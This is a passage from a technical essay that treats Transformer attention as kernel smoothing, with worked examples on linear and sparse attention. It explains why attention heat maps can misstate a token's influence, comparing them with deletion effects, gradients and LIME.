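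Many current language models use *rotary* position embeddings, which don't separate content from position so neatly. They rotate each pair of entries in a query or key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating both vectors by the same extra angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens. For a single pair of entries, the score is proportional to $\cos(\beta - \omega n)$, where $\beta$ is the angle between query and key before the rotation, $n$ is the distance in tokens and $\omega$ is the fixed angle of rotation per token. The effect of distance so depends on the content, through $\beta$.

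Bunks, Dixon and Di Giorgi (2025), in *Composing Kernel Models with Self-Attention*, write rotary attention as a Nadaraya-Watson estimator and replace the rotation with eight explicit kernels of distance. Each kernel multiplies an exponential decay by a periodic wave, both with learned widths, and the model multiplies the sum of the eight by the content kernel. Bunks and colleagues trained small character-level models on about 13 million characters of Charles Dickens. The decaying waves gave the lowest validation loss, decay alone came second, and both beat rotary embeddings. Results from one small corpus are weak evidence that the design makes a better language model. But it helps someone who wants to read the weights, because its distance factor is the same for every word and can be plotted as a single curve.

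### The shape of the kernel and the content of the values

Tsai and colleagues also tried four kernels on the content of the tokens. They ran each one with separate query and key matrices, and again with one shared matrix, which makes the kernel symmetric.

| Kernel | BLEU, separate | BLEU, shared | Perplexity, separate | Perplexity, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $q \cdot k$ | failed | failed | failed | failed |
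| Polynomial, $(q \cdot k)^2$ | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

Training with the linear kernel did not converge. Tsai and colleagues attribute this to its negative scores, which a kernel smoother does not allow, and the worked example supports their explanation. With keys 0, 1 and 2, the linear kernel gives valid weights of 0, 0.333 and 0.667. Subtracting 1 from every key does not change the softmax weights, but the linear scores become −1, 0 and 1. The formula divides by the sum of the scores, which is now zero, so the linear weights are undefined.

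Squaring the dot product makes all scores non-negative but discards their sign. For keys −1, 0 and 1, the polynomial kernel gives weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so a key pointing away from the query counts as much as one pointing towards it. In a heat map of such a head, a dark cell could mean strong agreement or strong opposition. Tsai and colleagues attribute the polynomial's weaker results to its finite feature space, since the exponential and Gaussian kernels have infinite ones. They tested only this one polynomial, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the finite feature space from that of the lost sign.

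The exponential and Gaussian kernels perform about equally well. They differ only in the key-length factor derived in the previous section, so that factor was evidently unnecessary for these models. Sharing the matrix also reduces performance only slightly, which is mildly surprising given the example of the verb and its subject. Two features of the set-up may make this restriction matter less. A model that predicts the next word only compares later queries with earlier keys, so it uses each pair in one direction, and the position kernel in the Wikipedia experiment remained asymmetric.

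Position vectors in the values turned out to be unnecessary. Tsai and colleagues compared values made from content plus position with values made from content alone, under all four position schemes and on both tasks. Content alone was slightly better in all eight comparisons, with the largest gains at 0.30 BLEU and 0.47 perplexity. Position helps to decide how much weight each token gets, and the vectors being averaged can do without it. (What a value contributes to an explanation is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

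### Order from the mask

A model that writes text also gets information about order from its filter $M$, usually called the causal mask, which limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. Tsai and colleagues prove that this makes attention sensitive to order. In their proof, if a token lies outside the set that a query averages over, some reordering of the text moves it into the set and changes the average.

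Suppose the second of the three tokens in the worked example has query 1. Under a causal mask, it attends only to the first two tokens, with weights of 0.269 and 0.731, and its output is 17.31. If the first and third tokens swap places, it attends to the tokens with keys 2 and 1, and its output is 27.31. Without the mask, its output is 25.75 in either order.

With one masked layer, the output at the last token doesn't depend on the order of the earlier tokens, because the last token draws on all of them. Adding a second layer can make the output depend on order, because the first layer computes each earlier token's vector only from that token and the ones before it, so the vectors differ according to their place in the text.

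Tsai and colleagues measured how far this goes by removing the position vectors.

| Position information | BLEU, translation | Perplexity, WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 34.71 | 24.28 |
| Everywhere except in the masked attention | 34.49 | not applicable |
| Nowhere | 14.47 | 30.92 |

The translation system gets barely worse when only its masked attention loses position information. It gets much worse when all its attention does, because the part that processes the German sentence has no mask and receives the words as an unordered collection. The model of Wikipedia text, in which all attention is masked, gets worse without position information but still works. Its perplexity is then 30.92, about the same as the 30.97 of the original scheme with added position vectors. A heat map from such a model can therefore partly reflect word order even without position information.

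### Feature maps and linear-time attention

For a text of $N$ tokens, softmax attention computes a score for every pair, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, used the kernel form to avoid this. Suppose the kernel is a dot product of transformed vectors, $K(q, k) = \phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, for some *feature map* $\phi$. The query then no longer needs to meet each key separately, because it can be moved outside the sums:

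$$o = \frac{\sum_j \big(\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k_j)\big)\, v_j}{\sum_j \phi(q) \cdot \phi(k_j)} = \frac{\phi(q)^{\top} \sum_j \phi(k_j)\, v_j^{\top}}{\phi(q)^{\top} \sum_j \phi(k_j)} .$$

The two sums on the right are the same for every query, so the model computes them once, and the work grows linearly with $N$. Under a causal mask, the model keeps the sums as running totals and adds one term to each per token. The layer is then a recurrent network with a fixed-size state, and it can discard each key and value after use.

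The exponential kernel has no exact feature map of finite length. Its series,

$$e^{q \cdot k} = 1 + q \cdot k + \frac{(q \cdot k)^2}{2} + \frac{(q \cdot k)^3}{6} + \dots ,$$

shows why. Each term is a polynomial kernel with a finite feature map, but the maps grow quickly and the series never ends. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) identifies the plain form of linear attention, which has no feature map, with the first-order term of this series, and sees in the missing terms the reason for its weaker performance. Stopping after the second-order term would give the tokens of the worked example weights of 0.118, 0.294 and 0.588. For keys with 64 entries this already takes thousands of features. Katharopoulos and colleagues estimate that it pays off once a text has more tokens than the square of the number of entries, here 4,096. They also cite Tsai and colleagues for the view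 that a polynomial kernel works as well as the exponential, which is more generous than the numbers above.

In their own experiments they chose a map that needs less computation and is not closely related to the exponential kernel. It replaces each entry $x$ by $x + 1$ if $x$ is positive and by $e^x$ otherwise, so all features, and therefore all weights, are positive. A model with this map generated images of handwritten digits more than 300 times as fast as a softmax model, at slightly worse quality (0.644 against 0.621 bits per pixel). The softmax implementation in that comparison did not store past keys and values, and the speed-up would be smaller against one that did. Quality fell more in speech recognition, where the linear model got 8.08% of the phonemes wrong and the softmax model 5.12%.

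Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, instead approximate the softmax kernel itself. Their method rests on an identity for random vectors $\omega$ with independent, normally distributed entries (the factor $\sqrt d$ is absorbed into $q$ and $k$):

$$e^{q \cdot k} = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\Big[ e^{\omega \cdot q - \|q\|^2/2}\; e^{\omega \cdot k - \|k\|^2/2} \Big] .$$

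Drawing $m$ such vectors gives $m$ features, and the average of their products is correct in expectation. An older method approximated the Gaussian kernel with sines and cosines, which can be negative. This approximation is least accurate where the kernel is close to zero, as it is for most pairs of tokens, so a query's estimated weights could add up to a negative number. Choromanski and colleagues found that this stopped training or led to poor models. The exponential features are always positive, and their error vanishes as the kernel approaches zero. Making the random vectors perpendicular reduces the error further.

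This estimate is least reliable for the largest weights, which are the darkest cells in a heat map and the ones its readers care about most. The paper's error formula implies that the squared relative error of a kernel score with independent draws is $(e^{\|q+k\|^2} - 1)/m$. In the worked example, bringing the typical error down to 10% takes about 170 features for the first token, 5,400 for the second and 810,000 for the third. In practice, methods of this kind blur attention that is concentrated on a few tokens, as *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes.

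### What linear attention does to the weights

A linear attention layer never computes individual weights. If the keys are still available, you can recover the weights by dividing each $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k_j)$ by the sum of these products. With positive features, the weights are still non-negative and sum to 1, but they behave differently from softmax weights.

Linear attention usually spreads its weight more evenly than softmax attention does. In the worked example, the feature map of Katharopoulos and colleagues gives weights of 0.167, 0.333 and 0.5, and an output of 23.33. *PolaFormer* (2025) and *The Hedgehog & the Porcupine* (2024) both find this flatter pattern and treat it as a cause of linear attention's poorer performance. *Norm×Direction* (2025) traces part of the difference to the length of the query. A longer query sharpens softmax weights. With a feature map that sets negative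 entries to zero, doubling the query doubles every score, so the weights stay the same after dividing by the total. A heat map of these weights is easier to interpret because its contrast doesn't depend on query length, but the model loses a way of concentrating on a few tokens.

The order of the weights can change as well. *The Hedgehog & the Porcupine* reports that under existing feature maps a token's weight can fall as its dot product with the query rises. For example, the query (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with the key (1, 0) and 3 with the key (0, −3). Softmax gives the second key about four times the weight of the first, while the feature map of Katharopoulos and colleagues gives it less than half the weight of the first.

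A softmax model and its linear replacement may also give weight to different tokens. *Linearizing Large Language Models* (2024) describes converting Mistral, an open language model, to linear attention by further training. A comparison across every layer and head showed that the new weights do not approximate the old ones, even after rescaling to make up for the converted model's lack of normalisation.

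Layers with a fixed-size state have no softmax weights, but we can often still work out how much each earlier token contributed to the current output. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) does this for three families of such models, Mamba, Griffin and RWKV, and plots the result like an attention matrix. The plots show absolute values, scaled to a common range, so they don't show whether a token's contribution was positive or negative. The paper also uses these matrices to build explanation maps for images, and describes its samples as sharper and more accurate than those of earlier methods. A map that traces the object in a picture looks plausible, but it may not be faithful to the model's computation.

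Researchers are still looking for better kernels, mostly to improve accuracy and reduce computation. In *Spectraformer*, Nguyen, Joshi and Salim (2024) compared 18 ways of constructing random features on three text tasks and concluded that different kernels suit different tasks. In *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers*, Badiei Khuzani, Honnaiah and colleagues (2026) used the training labels to shape the features before training the rest of the network. In small models that classify sentences from film reviews, this raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.1% with one type of feature map and lowered it from 80.5% to 79.0% with another.

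All of these comparisons, including those of Tsai and colleagues, average over a test set. An engineer can use them to choose a kernel, but they don't show a user why the model classified a particular review as negative. The kernel that performs best on average may still give a large weight to a word that didn't affect that classification.

### Kernels with bounded support

Softmax gives every token it scores some weight. In a text of 10,000 tokens, half of a query's weight can be spread over tokens that get about 0.00005 each, too little to see on a heat map. Some statistical kernels avoid this because they are exactly zero beyond a certain distance. The *Epanechnikov kernel*, for instance, is proportional to $1 - \|q - k\|^2/h^2$ within the bandwidth $h$ and zero outside it.

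Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, show that several existing forms of sparse attention are smoothers of this type. The best known is *sparsemax*, which subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from all the scores and sets anything negative to zero:

$$w_i = \max(0,\; s_i - \tau), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i w_i = 1 .$$

For queries and keys of length 1, this is the Epanechnikov kernel with a bandwidth that adapts to each query. If the bandwidth were fixed, the formula would divide zero by zero for any query with no key in range. Choosing $\tau$ separately for each query widens the kernel until enough keys fall inside.

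Raising the kernel to the power $r$ gives a whole family, known as *entmax*. It runs from sparsemax at $r = 1$ through the *biweight* ($r = 2$) and *triweight* ($r = 3$) kernels towards softmax as $r$ grows without limit. Applied to the scores 0, 1 and 2 of the worked example, these rules give the following weights, with linear attention added for comparison. (The keys here differ in length, so the match with the named kernels is not exact.)

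| Rule | Related kernel | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, map of Katharopoulos and colleagues | | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 23.33 |
| Softmax | Gaussian | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 25.75 |
| Entmax, $r = 3$ | Triweight | 0.016 | 0.203 | 0.781 | 27.64 |
| Entmax, $r = 2$ | Biweight | 0 | 0.169 | 0.831 | 28.31 |
| Sparsemax, $r = 1$ | Epanechnikov | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30.00 |

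Santos and colleagues tested these kernels in Memory Mosaics, a relative of the Transformer in which queries and keys are the same vectors, as in classical smoothing. With 12 layers, most of the kernels predicted simple children's stories about equally well. The sparse kernels were better at recalling stored items from sequences much longer than those in training. At 32 times the training length, 61% of answers were fully correct with the triweight kernel, against 27% with a Gaussian kernel cut off after the 32 nearest keys. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and Santos and colleagues leave open whether the benefits carry over to larger ones.

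A weight of exactly zero is easier to interpret than a small positive one, because it means the token's value contributes nothing to this head's output for this query. The token can still affect the prediction through another head, or through a neighbour whose vector already contains some of the token's content.

### Sparse weights as explanations

Several researchers had recommended sparse attention, arguing that a short list of words makes a better explanation than a long one. Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested this in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021). They compared softmax with sparsemax in classifiers trained on film reviews (IMDb and SST) and newsgroup posts (20News). Each classifier used either a recurrent encoder like the one in the 2019 dispute or a small Transformer. For each text, they computed Kendall's tau between the attention weights and the gradient importance,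 first of the input words and then of the encoder's vectors, which attention averages.

| Model and data | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, 20News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
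| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

In the recurrent model, sparse attention weights rank the encoder's vectors almost exactly as gradients do. Some of this agreement is automatic, since a vector with a weight of exactly zero normally has a gradient of exactly zero too. Sparsity does not bring the same improvement for words. Agreement falls in four of the six cases, clearly for the Transformer on IMDb, and rises clearly in only one. Identifying a few important vectors does not identify a few important words, because each vector draws on much of the text. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the words influence a vector, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all have the same), and found averages between 0.46 and 0.93.

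Meister and colleagues also suggest that sparsity makes matters worse by pushing the encoder to mix words more thoroughly, but their results give this little support. Influence on a vector was slightly more concentrated under sparsemax in five of the six comparisons. They also report that importance for the prediction spreads over more words as sparsity increases, but the correlations they give are negative, which means the reverse under their definitions. Their results do support the more modest finding that sparse weights are no better a guide to the important words. They mention an earlier study by Treviso and Martins in which sparsity did help, by a different measure.

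More recent work makes a better case for sparsity, though for a different kind of explanation. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took trained language models and gave each pair of tokens in each head a gate that is either open or closed. They trained the models further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss near its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

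To test whether the sparse models were easier to understand, Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. They replaced the activity of individual heads with their activity on an altered prompt, ranked the heads by the effect on the answer, and kept the top ones. Across their tasks, the sets for the sparse models contained up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections. In a task where the model has to continue a repeated string of letters, the remaining heads showed a clean pattern in which each token draws on one earlier token at a fixed distance.

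This result does not contradict Meister and colleagues, who asked whether the weights of sparse attention point to the words that matter. In their recurrent models, sparsity did not limit the mixing that happens before attention. Draye and colleagues closed gates in every layer, which leaves few routes for information to travel between tokens. They also selected heads by intervening on them, so their evidence that a head matters does not come from its weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, says that the approach makes attention patterns interpretable but has the drawback of requiring a trained model to be fine-tuned. Fine-tuning produces a new model, and a simple circuit found in it may not be the one the original model used.

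The gates also let a head's weights add up to less than 1, because Draye and colleagues multiply the softmax weights by 0 or 1 and do not rescale them afterwards. If the gates for the first two tokens of the worked example close, the third keeps its weight of 0.665 and the head returns 19.96. Rescaling that weight to 1 would give 30. In the sparse GPT-2, a query has far fewer than one open connection per head on average, so most heads return nothing for most tokens. A softmax head without gates cannot do this, because its weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant to the query.

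## What a single weight measures

Suppose the value of the third token in the worked example rises from 30 to 31 and nothing else changes. The output rises from 25.75 to 26.42. The difference is 0.665, the third token's weight. The same rule holds for every token, because the output is the sum $o = \sum_i w_i v_i$, and so

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial v_i} = w_i .$$

An attention weight is the rate at which a head's output changes with one token's value when the weights and the other tokens' values are held fixed. The output is linear in the values, so this is exact for changes of any size. If the values are vectors, it applies to each entry separately.

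Statisticians interpret the weights of a kernel smoother in the same way. They collect them in a *smoother matrix*, which *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) defines as having one row of weights per prediction. An attention heat map with one row per query is a matrix of this kind. For the estate agent, an entry gives the error in an estimate if one recorded price is off by one euro. This is useful to know because a price can be wrong while the size of the flat is right. An attention weight likewise gives exactly how much of a change in a token's value reaches the output if the key stays the same, but a Transformer computes both from the same vector, so replacing a word normally changes both.

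Someone looking at an attention heat map usually wants to know how much a token mattered to the output. We can test this by removing the token or changing it slightly and measuring how the output changes, but in general neither result equals the token's attention weight.

### Deleting a token

When a token disappears, the softmax divides by a smaller sum and the other weights grow. Each remaining weight $w_j$ becomes $w_j/(1-w_i)$, where $i$ is the deleted token, so the new output is

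$$o_{-i} = \frac{o - w_i v_i}{1 - w_i} .$$

Subtracting the old output gives the effect of the deletion:

$$o_{-i} - o = \frac{w_i}{1-w_i}\,(o - v_i) .$$

The fraction depends only on the weight, and is 0.11 for a weight of 0.1, 1 for a weight of 0.5 and 9 for a weight of 0.9. The length of $o - v_i$ is the distance between the output and the token's value, which a heat map doesn't show. In the worked example, the two factors account for the leave-one-out changes given earlier.

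| Token | Weight $w$ | $w/(1-w)$ | Output − value | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.090 | 0.099 | 15.75 | +1.56 |
| Second | 0.245 | 0.324 | 5.75 | +1.86 |
| Third | 0.665 | 1.987 | −4.25 | −8.44 |

The second token's larger weight makes so little difference because its value is much closer to the output than the first token's. If the second value were 25, the order of the effects would reverse. Deleting the second token would then change the output by 0.64, and deleting the first would change it by 1.68.

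A token whose value equals the output has no deletion effect, whatever its weight. The first two tokens alone give an output of 17.31. If the third token's value were also 17.31, the output would be the same with or without it, although its cell would still be the darkest in the heat map. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) concludes that a token is important only if it receives a non-negligible weight and its value clearly differs from the current output.

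The formula resembles one that statisticians use to check a smoother without refitting it each time they leave out an observation. In *Assessing prediction error of nonparametric regression and classification under Bregman divergence*, leaving out an observation changes the fit at that point by roughly $-H/(1-H)$ times the gap between the observed and fitted values, up to a scale factor, where $H$ measures how strongly the observation influences its own fit.

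The effects of deleting several tokens do not simply add up. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the formula for a set $J$ of tokens:

$$o_{-J} - o = \frac{\sum_{i \in J} w_i\,(o - v_i)}{1 - \sum_{i \in J} w_i} .$$

Deleting the first two tokens of the example together raises the output by 4.25, more than the 3.42 obtained by adding the effects of deleting them separately. The effects of two tokens can also cancel if their values lie on opposite sides of the output, so deleting both may hardly change the output even when deleting either one alone would.

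Engineers use these formulas to save memory. Many programs shrink a language model's store of past keys and values by discarding the tokens with the smallest attention weights. In *CAOTE*, Goel, Park and colleagues (2025) objected that the weights lack information about what a token contributes to the output, and they scored tokens by the size of the deletion effect. This raised the overall accuracy of three existing methods based on attention weights. Zhang and colleagues used a similar score, the sum of the squared deletion effects for the last eight queries. They kept 5% of the stored tokens in texts of about 128,000 tokens and measured average accuracy on RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks. SnapKV, in the table below, scores tokens by attention weights alone.

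| Model | Full store | SnapKV | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.84 | 79.57 | 82.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.01 | 76.68 | 83.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.02 | 77.72 | 85.40 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from two of the eleven tasks. It may also come partly from the squaring, which favours tokens that matter a lot to a single query. CriticalKV, another method that takes the values into account, did slightly worse than SnapKV on the Llama model. Still, the deletion effect better identified which tokens a current language model can do without.

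The formula is exact for one head and one query if the other tokens' vectors stay the same. Removing a word from a full model's input also changes those vectors in later layers, so erasure experiments on full models include effects that the formula omits.

### The effect through the key

Gradient importance measures the effect of a slight change to a token. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) derived the gradient exactly for a small classifier of film reviews. Their model has a single attention layer, in which each token's embedding $e_t$ (its word vector plus its position vector) gives a key $k_t = W_k e_t$ and a value $v_t = W_v e_t$. Each head has only one query $q$, which belongs to a special marker added to every text, so $q$ stays fixed when the words change. A final linear layer multiplies each head's output by a vector $\theta$, and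 the model classifies a review as positive if the average of these products over the heads is above zero.

For one head, with $f = \theta \cdot o$, their Theorem 4.1 gives

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \underbrace{w_t\, W_v^{\top}\theta}_{\text{through the value}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{w_t}{\sqrt d}\,\big(\theta\cdot (v_t - o)\big)\, W_k^{\top} q}_{\text{through the key}} .$$

With several heads, the gradient is the average of these expressions.

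The value term contains the derivative $w_t$ from above. The vector $W_v^{\top}\theta$ converts a change in the embedding into a change in the value, and then in the result. This vector is the same for every token, so the value term is larger for one token than for another only if its weight is larger.

The key term describes the effect of changing the token's score. Moving the embedding along $W_k^{\top} q/\sqrt d$ raises the score, which gives the token more weight and the others less. This raises the result if $\theta \cdot v_t$ for the token's value $v_t$ is greater than $\theta \cdot o$ for the current output $o$, and lowers it if it is smaller.

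In the worked example, let each token's embedding equal its key (0, 1 and 2) and let the value be 10 plus 10 times the embedding. The query stays at 1 and $\theta$ is 1. (The constant 10 does not affect the gradient formula.)

| Token | Weight | Through the value | Through the key | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.090 | 0.90 | −1.42 | −0.52 |
| Second | 0.245 | 2.45 | −1.41 | 1.04 |
| Third | 0.665 | 6.65 | 2.83 | 9.48 |

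The first token has a positive weight and a negative gradient. A small increase in its embedding raises its value, which raises the output. It also raises the token's weight, and because the token's value of 10 is far below the output of 25.75, the extra weight lowers the output more than the higher value raises it.

The gradient and the deletion effect can also disagree. If a token's value equals the output, deleting the token leaves the output unchanged. The key term of the gradient is also zero, but the value term is not, so altering the token slightly does change the output.

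Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, which removes the key term. In a one-head version of the model of Lopardo and colleagues, the size of such a gradient would be proportional to the attention weight, so the two would rank the tokens identically in every text. Because that agreement would follow from the formula, it wouldn't be independent evidence that the weights are faithful. The agreement was not automatic for the words in Jain and Wallace's own recurrent classifiers, because the encoder mixes the words before attention averages them. Lopardo and colleagues note that both terms of the full gradient contain $w_t$, which may explain part of its correlation with attention, though they warn that this need not hold in deeper models.

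Both terms also vanish as the weight goes to zero, so in this model a nearly white cell means that a slight change to the token has little effect. A larger change can have an effect very different from what the gradient suggests. If the embedding of the first token rises from 0 to 4, extrapolating from its gradient of −0.52 gives a fall in the output of about 2. Instead, the token's weight rises from 0.09 to 0.84, its value rises to 50, and the output rises from 25.75 to 46.46. Replacing one word with another often changes the embedding by a similarly large amount.

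### Later layers

In this classifier, $\theta$ stands for everything that happens after attention, and a heat map leaves it out. Changing $\theta$ from 1 to −1 in the worked example reverses every effect on the result without changing any attention weight. With several heads, each has its own part of the final layer, so a word can push the result up through one head and down through another. A heat map that averages the two heads' weights hides this.

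Deeper models have no fixed vector $\theta$. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) gives the general rule for the loss $L$, the error measure that training reduces. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight that query $i$ gives to token $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i w_{ij}\, u_i ,$$

where $u_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output for query $i$. Each weight now multiplies a different vector, which depends on the later layers and on the text. Two equally dark cells in the same column can therefore have very different consequences.

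### LIME and the final layer

Lopardo and colleagues also compared attention with LIME, a method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME explains a single prediction of any classifier without looking inside it, by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around that input. For text, it makes many copies of the document and replaces a random set of words in each with a marker for unknown words. It runs the classifier on every copy, then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit, according to a Gaussian kernel with its own bandwidth. Each word's explanation is its coefficient in the linear model, which is positive if the word's presence tends to raise the output and negative if it tends to lower it.

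The coefficients vary from run to run because the copies are random. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) proved that the coefficients converge to fixed limits as the number of copies grows. For a large bandwidth, a word's limit is three times the difference between the classifier's average output over copies that keep the word and the mean of such averages for all the words.

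In Theorem 5.1, Lopardo and colleagues work out this limit approximately for their own classifier. For one head and a text without repeated words, the coefficient of the word at position $t$ is

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\;\theta\cdot\big(w_t v_t - w'_t v'_t\big) ,$$

where $w'_t$ and $v'_t$ are the weight and value of the unknown-word marker at that position. The factor 3/2 is the same for every word and comes from LIME's way of choosing which words to remove. The coefficient compares what the word adds to the result, $w_t\,\theta\cdot v_t$, with what its replacement would add. A word that adds about as much as the marker gets a coefficient near zero, so the choice of marker matters.

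If the final layer maps a word's value to zero, so that $\theta \cdot v_t = 0$, the weight $w_t$ drops out of the formula however large it is. Lopardo and colleagues consider this an advantage of LIME, because the model has cancelled the word after attention, but a heat map of the attention weights would still show it as dark.

Their point about the heat map is right, but such a word can still affect the output. If the third value in the worked example is 0, the third token adds nothing to the sum but still takes two thirds of the weight, leaving one third for the others. The output is 5.79, and deleting the token raises it to 17.31.

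The approximation does not account for this displacement. Suppose all the values, including the marker's, are the same. The classifier then returns the same output for every copy, so all the LIME coefficients are exactly zero. The formula nonetheless gives a non-zero coefficient to any word whose weight differs from the marker's, unless $\theta$ maps the common value to zero. This discrepancy seems to arise because the proof bounds a small error for each token but does not add these errors up over the whole input. The approximation can still be good in practice. On a negative review of 99 tokens, its predictions were close to the LIME coefficients from five runs.

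LIME is also an imperfect standard for judging attention. In one example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The result of comparing a heat map with LIME can therefore depend on the bandwidth chosen.

Both theorems apply to a model with one layer, no residual connections, and no nonlinear step between attention and the result. Lopardo and colleagues consider residual connections easy to add to the analysis because they are linear. More layers would be harder to add, since approximation errors could grow from one layer to the next.

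In an appendix, Lopardo and colleagues report a first experiment on a deeper model, a classifier with six layers of six heads that labelled 82% of film reviews correctly. For one negative review, they compared the LIME coefficients with the first layer's attention weights, averaged over the heads. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the sign of the coefficients. Words with large weights here tended to affect the result more, mostly by pushing it towards "negative". Lopardo and colleagues see a significant relationship, but a single review is weak evidence for one.

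### The missing sign

An attention weight is never negative, so a heat map of attention weights gives the same colour to words that support the prediction and words that count against it. Lopardo and colleagues show a review in which attention, gradients and LIME all highlight the word "questionable". Only LIME and the gradient method that multiplies the gradient by the embedding mark its contribution as negative. Attention also ranks "popular" above "questionable", which none of the other methods does.

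Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often attention weights mislead because they have no sign. They removed the token or image region with the largest attention weight. If the model became more confident in its original prediction, the removed input had been working against that prediction, and they counted a violation. They removed inputs in three ways and averaged the results.

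They also tested scores that multiply each weight by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight. In the one-layer classifier with output $\theta \cdot o$, this gradient is $\theta \cdot v_t$ if the other weights stay fixed, so the product is $w_t\,\theta\cdot v_t$, the signed amount that the token adds to the output. The table shows the share of violations for reviews (Yelp), news topics (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0).

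| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Adding only the sign corrects many of the wrong directions without changing the top token. Adding only the size often changes the top token and helps at least as much, even though every score stays positive. Raw attention weights therefore fail in two separate ways here, because they lack a sign and because the largest weight often belongs to a token with little influence. The test counts even a tiny rise in confidence as a violation, so some of the 31% on Yelp may come from tokens that have little effect in either direction.

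Some heads in language models lower the probability of the words they give the most weight. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one in GPT-2 Small. After the words "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again. The head puts a large weight on the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war". They also collected cases from web text in which the head gave a token a large weight. In 78% of them, that token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. The head improves the model's predictions overall, so its large weights are useful, but they mark words the model should avoid repeating.

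Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found similar heads in three Pythia models, open language models released with snapshots from their training. Their test sentences have the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In each trained model, they picked the head whose removal most weakened the preference for the right name. They measured the head's weight on the second "John" and how much the head directly changed the score of "John".

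| Model size (parameters) | Weight on the repeated name | Direct effect on that name's score |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.934 | −6.22 |
| 410 million | 0.336 | −2.10 |
| 1 billion | 0.527 | −7.27 |

The heads contribute to the right answer. Replacing the selected head's output with its average reduced the right name's lead in all three models, by 2.66 in the smallest. A heat map of that head would show "John" as almost the only dark word, even though the model correctly answers "Mary".

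## Large weights on tokens that contribute little

Heads that lower a word's score still use the word they attend to most, but in many other heads the largest weight falls on a token that adds almost nothing to the output. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found this pattern in BERT, a Transformer that reads a whole text at once and learns by filling in missing words.

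### The separator token in BERT

Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through a version of BERT with 12 layers of 12 heads. Each passage had two paragraphs, with a separator token after each one. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators received more than half of the attention weight. Most passages were 128 tokens long, so an even spread would have given the separators about 1/64 of the weight.

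Clark and colleagues suggested that weight on a separator serves as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing, when a head's function does not apply. In one head in layer 8, for example, the direct object of a verb gives its largest weight to the verb in 87% of cases, while words that are not nouns mostly give theirs to a separator. Clark and colleagues doubted that separators collect a summary of each paragraph for other tokens to draw on, because a separator would then have to draw on the whole paragraph, but the separators put more than 90% of their weight on themselves and each other.

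To check this, they computed how fast BERT's training loss changes with each attention weight. From layer 5 on, the rate was very small for weights on the separators, so giving a separator slightly more or less weight hardly affects the prediction. The result fits the no-op account but doesn't show how the head produces a no-op. The separator's value vector might be short, or it might point in a direction that later layers don't use.

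### Why a softmax head cannot output nothing
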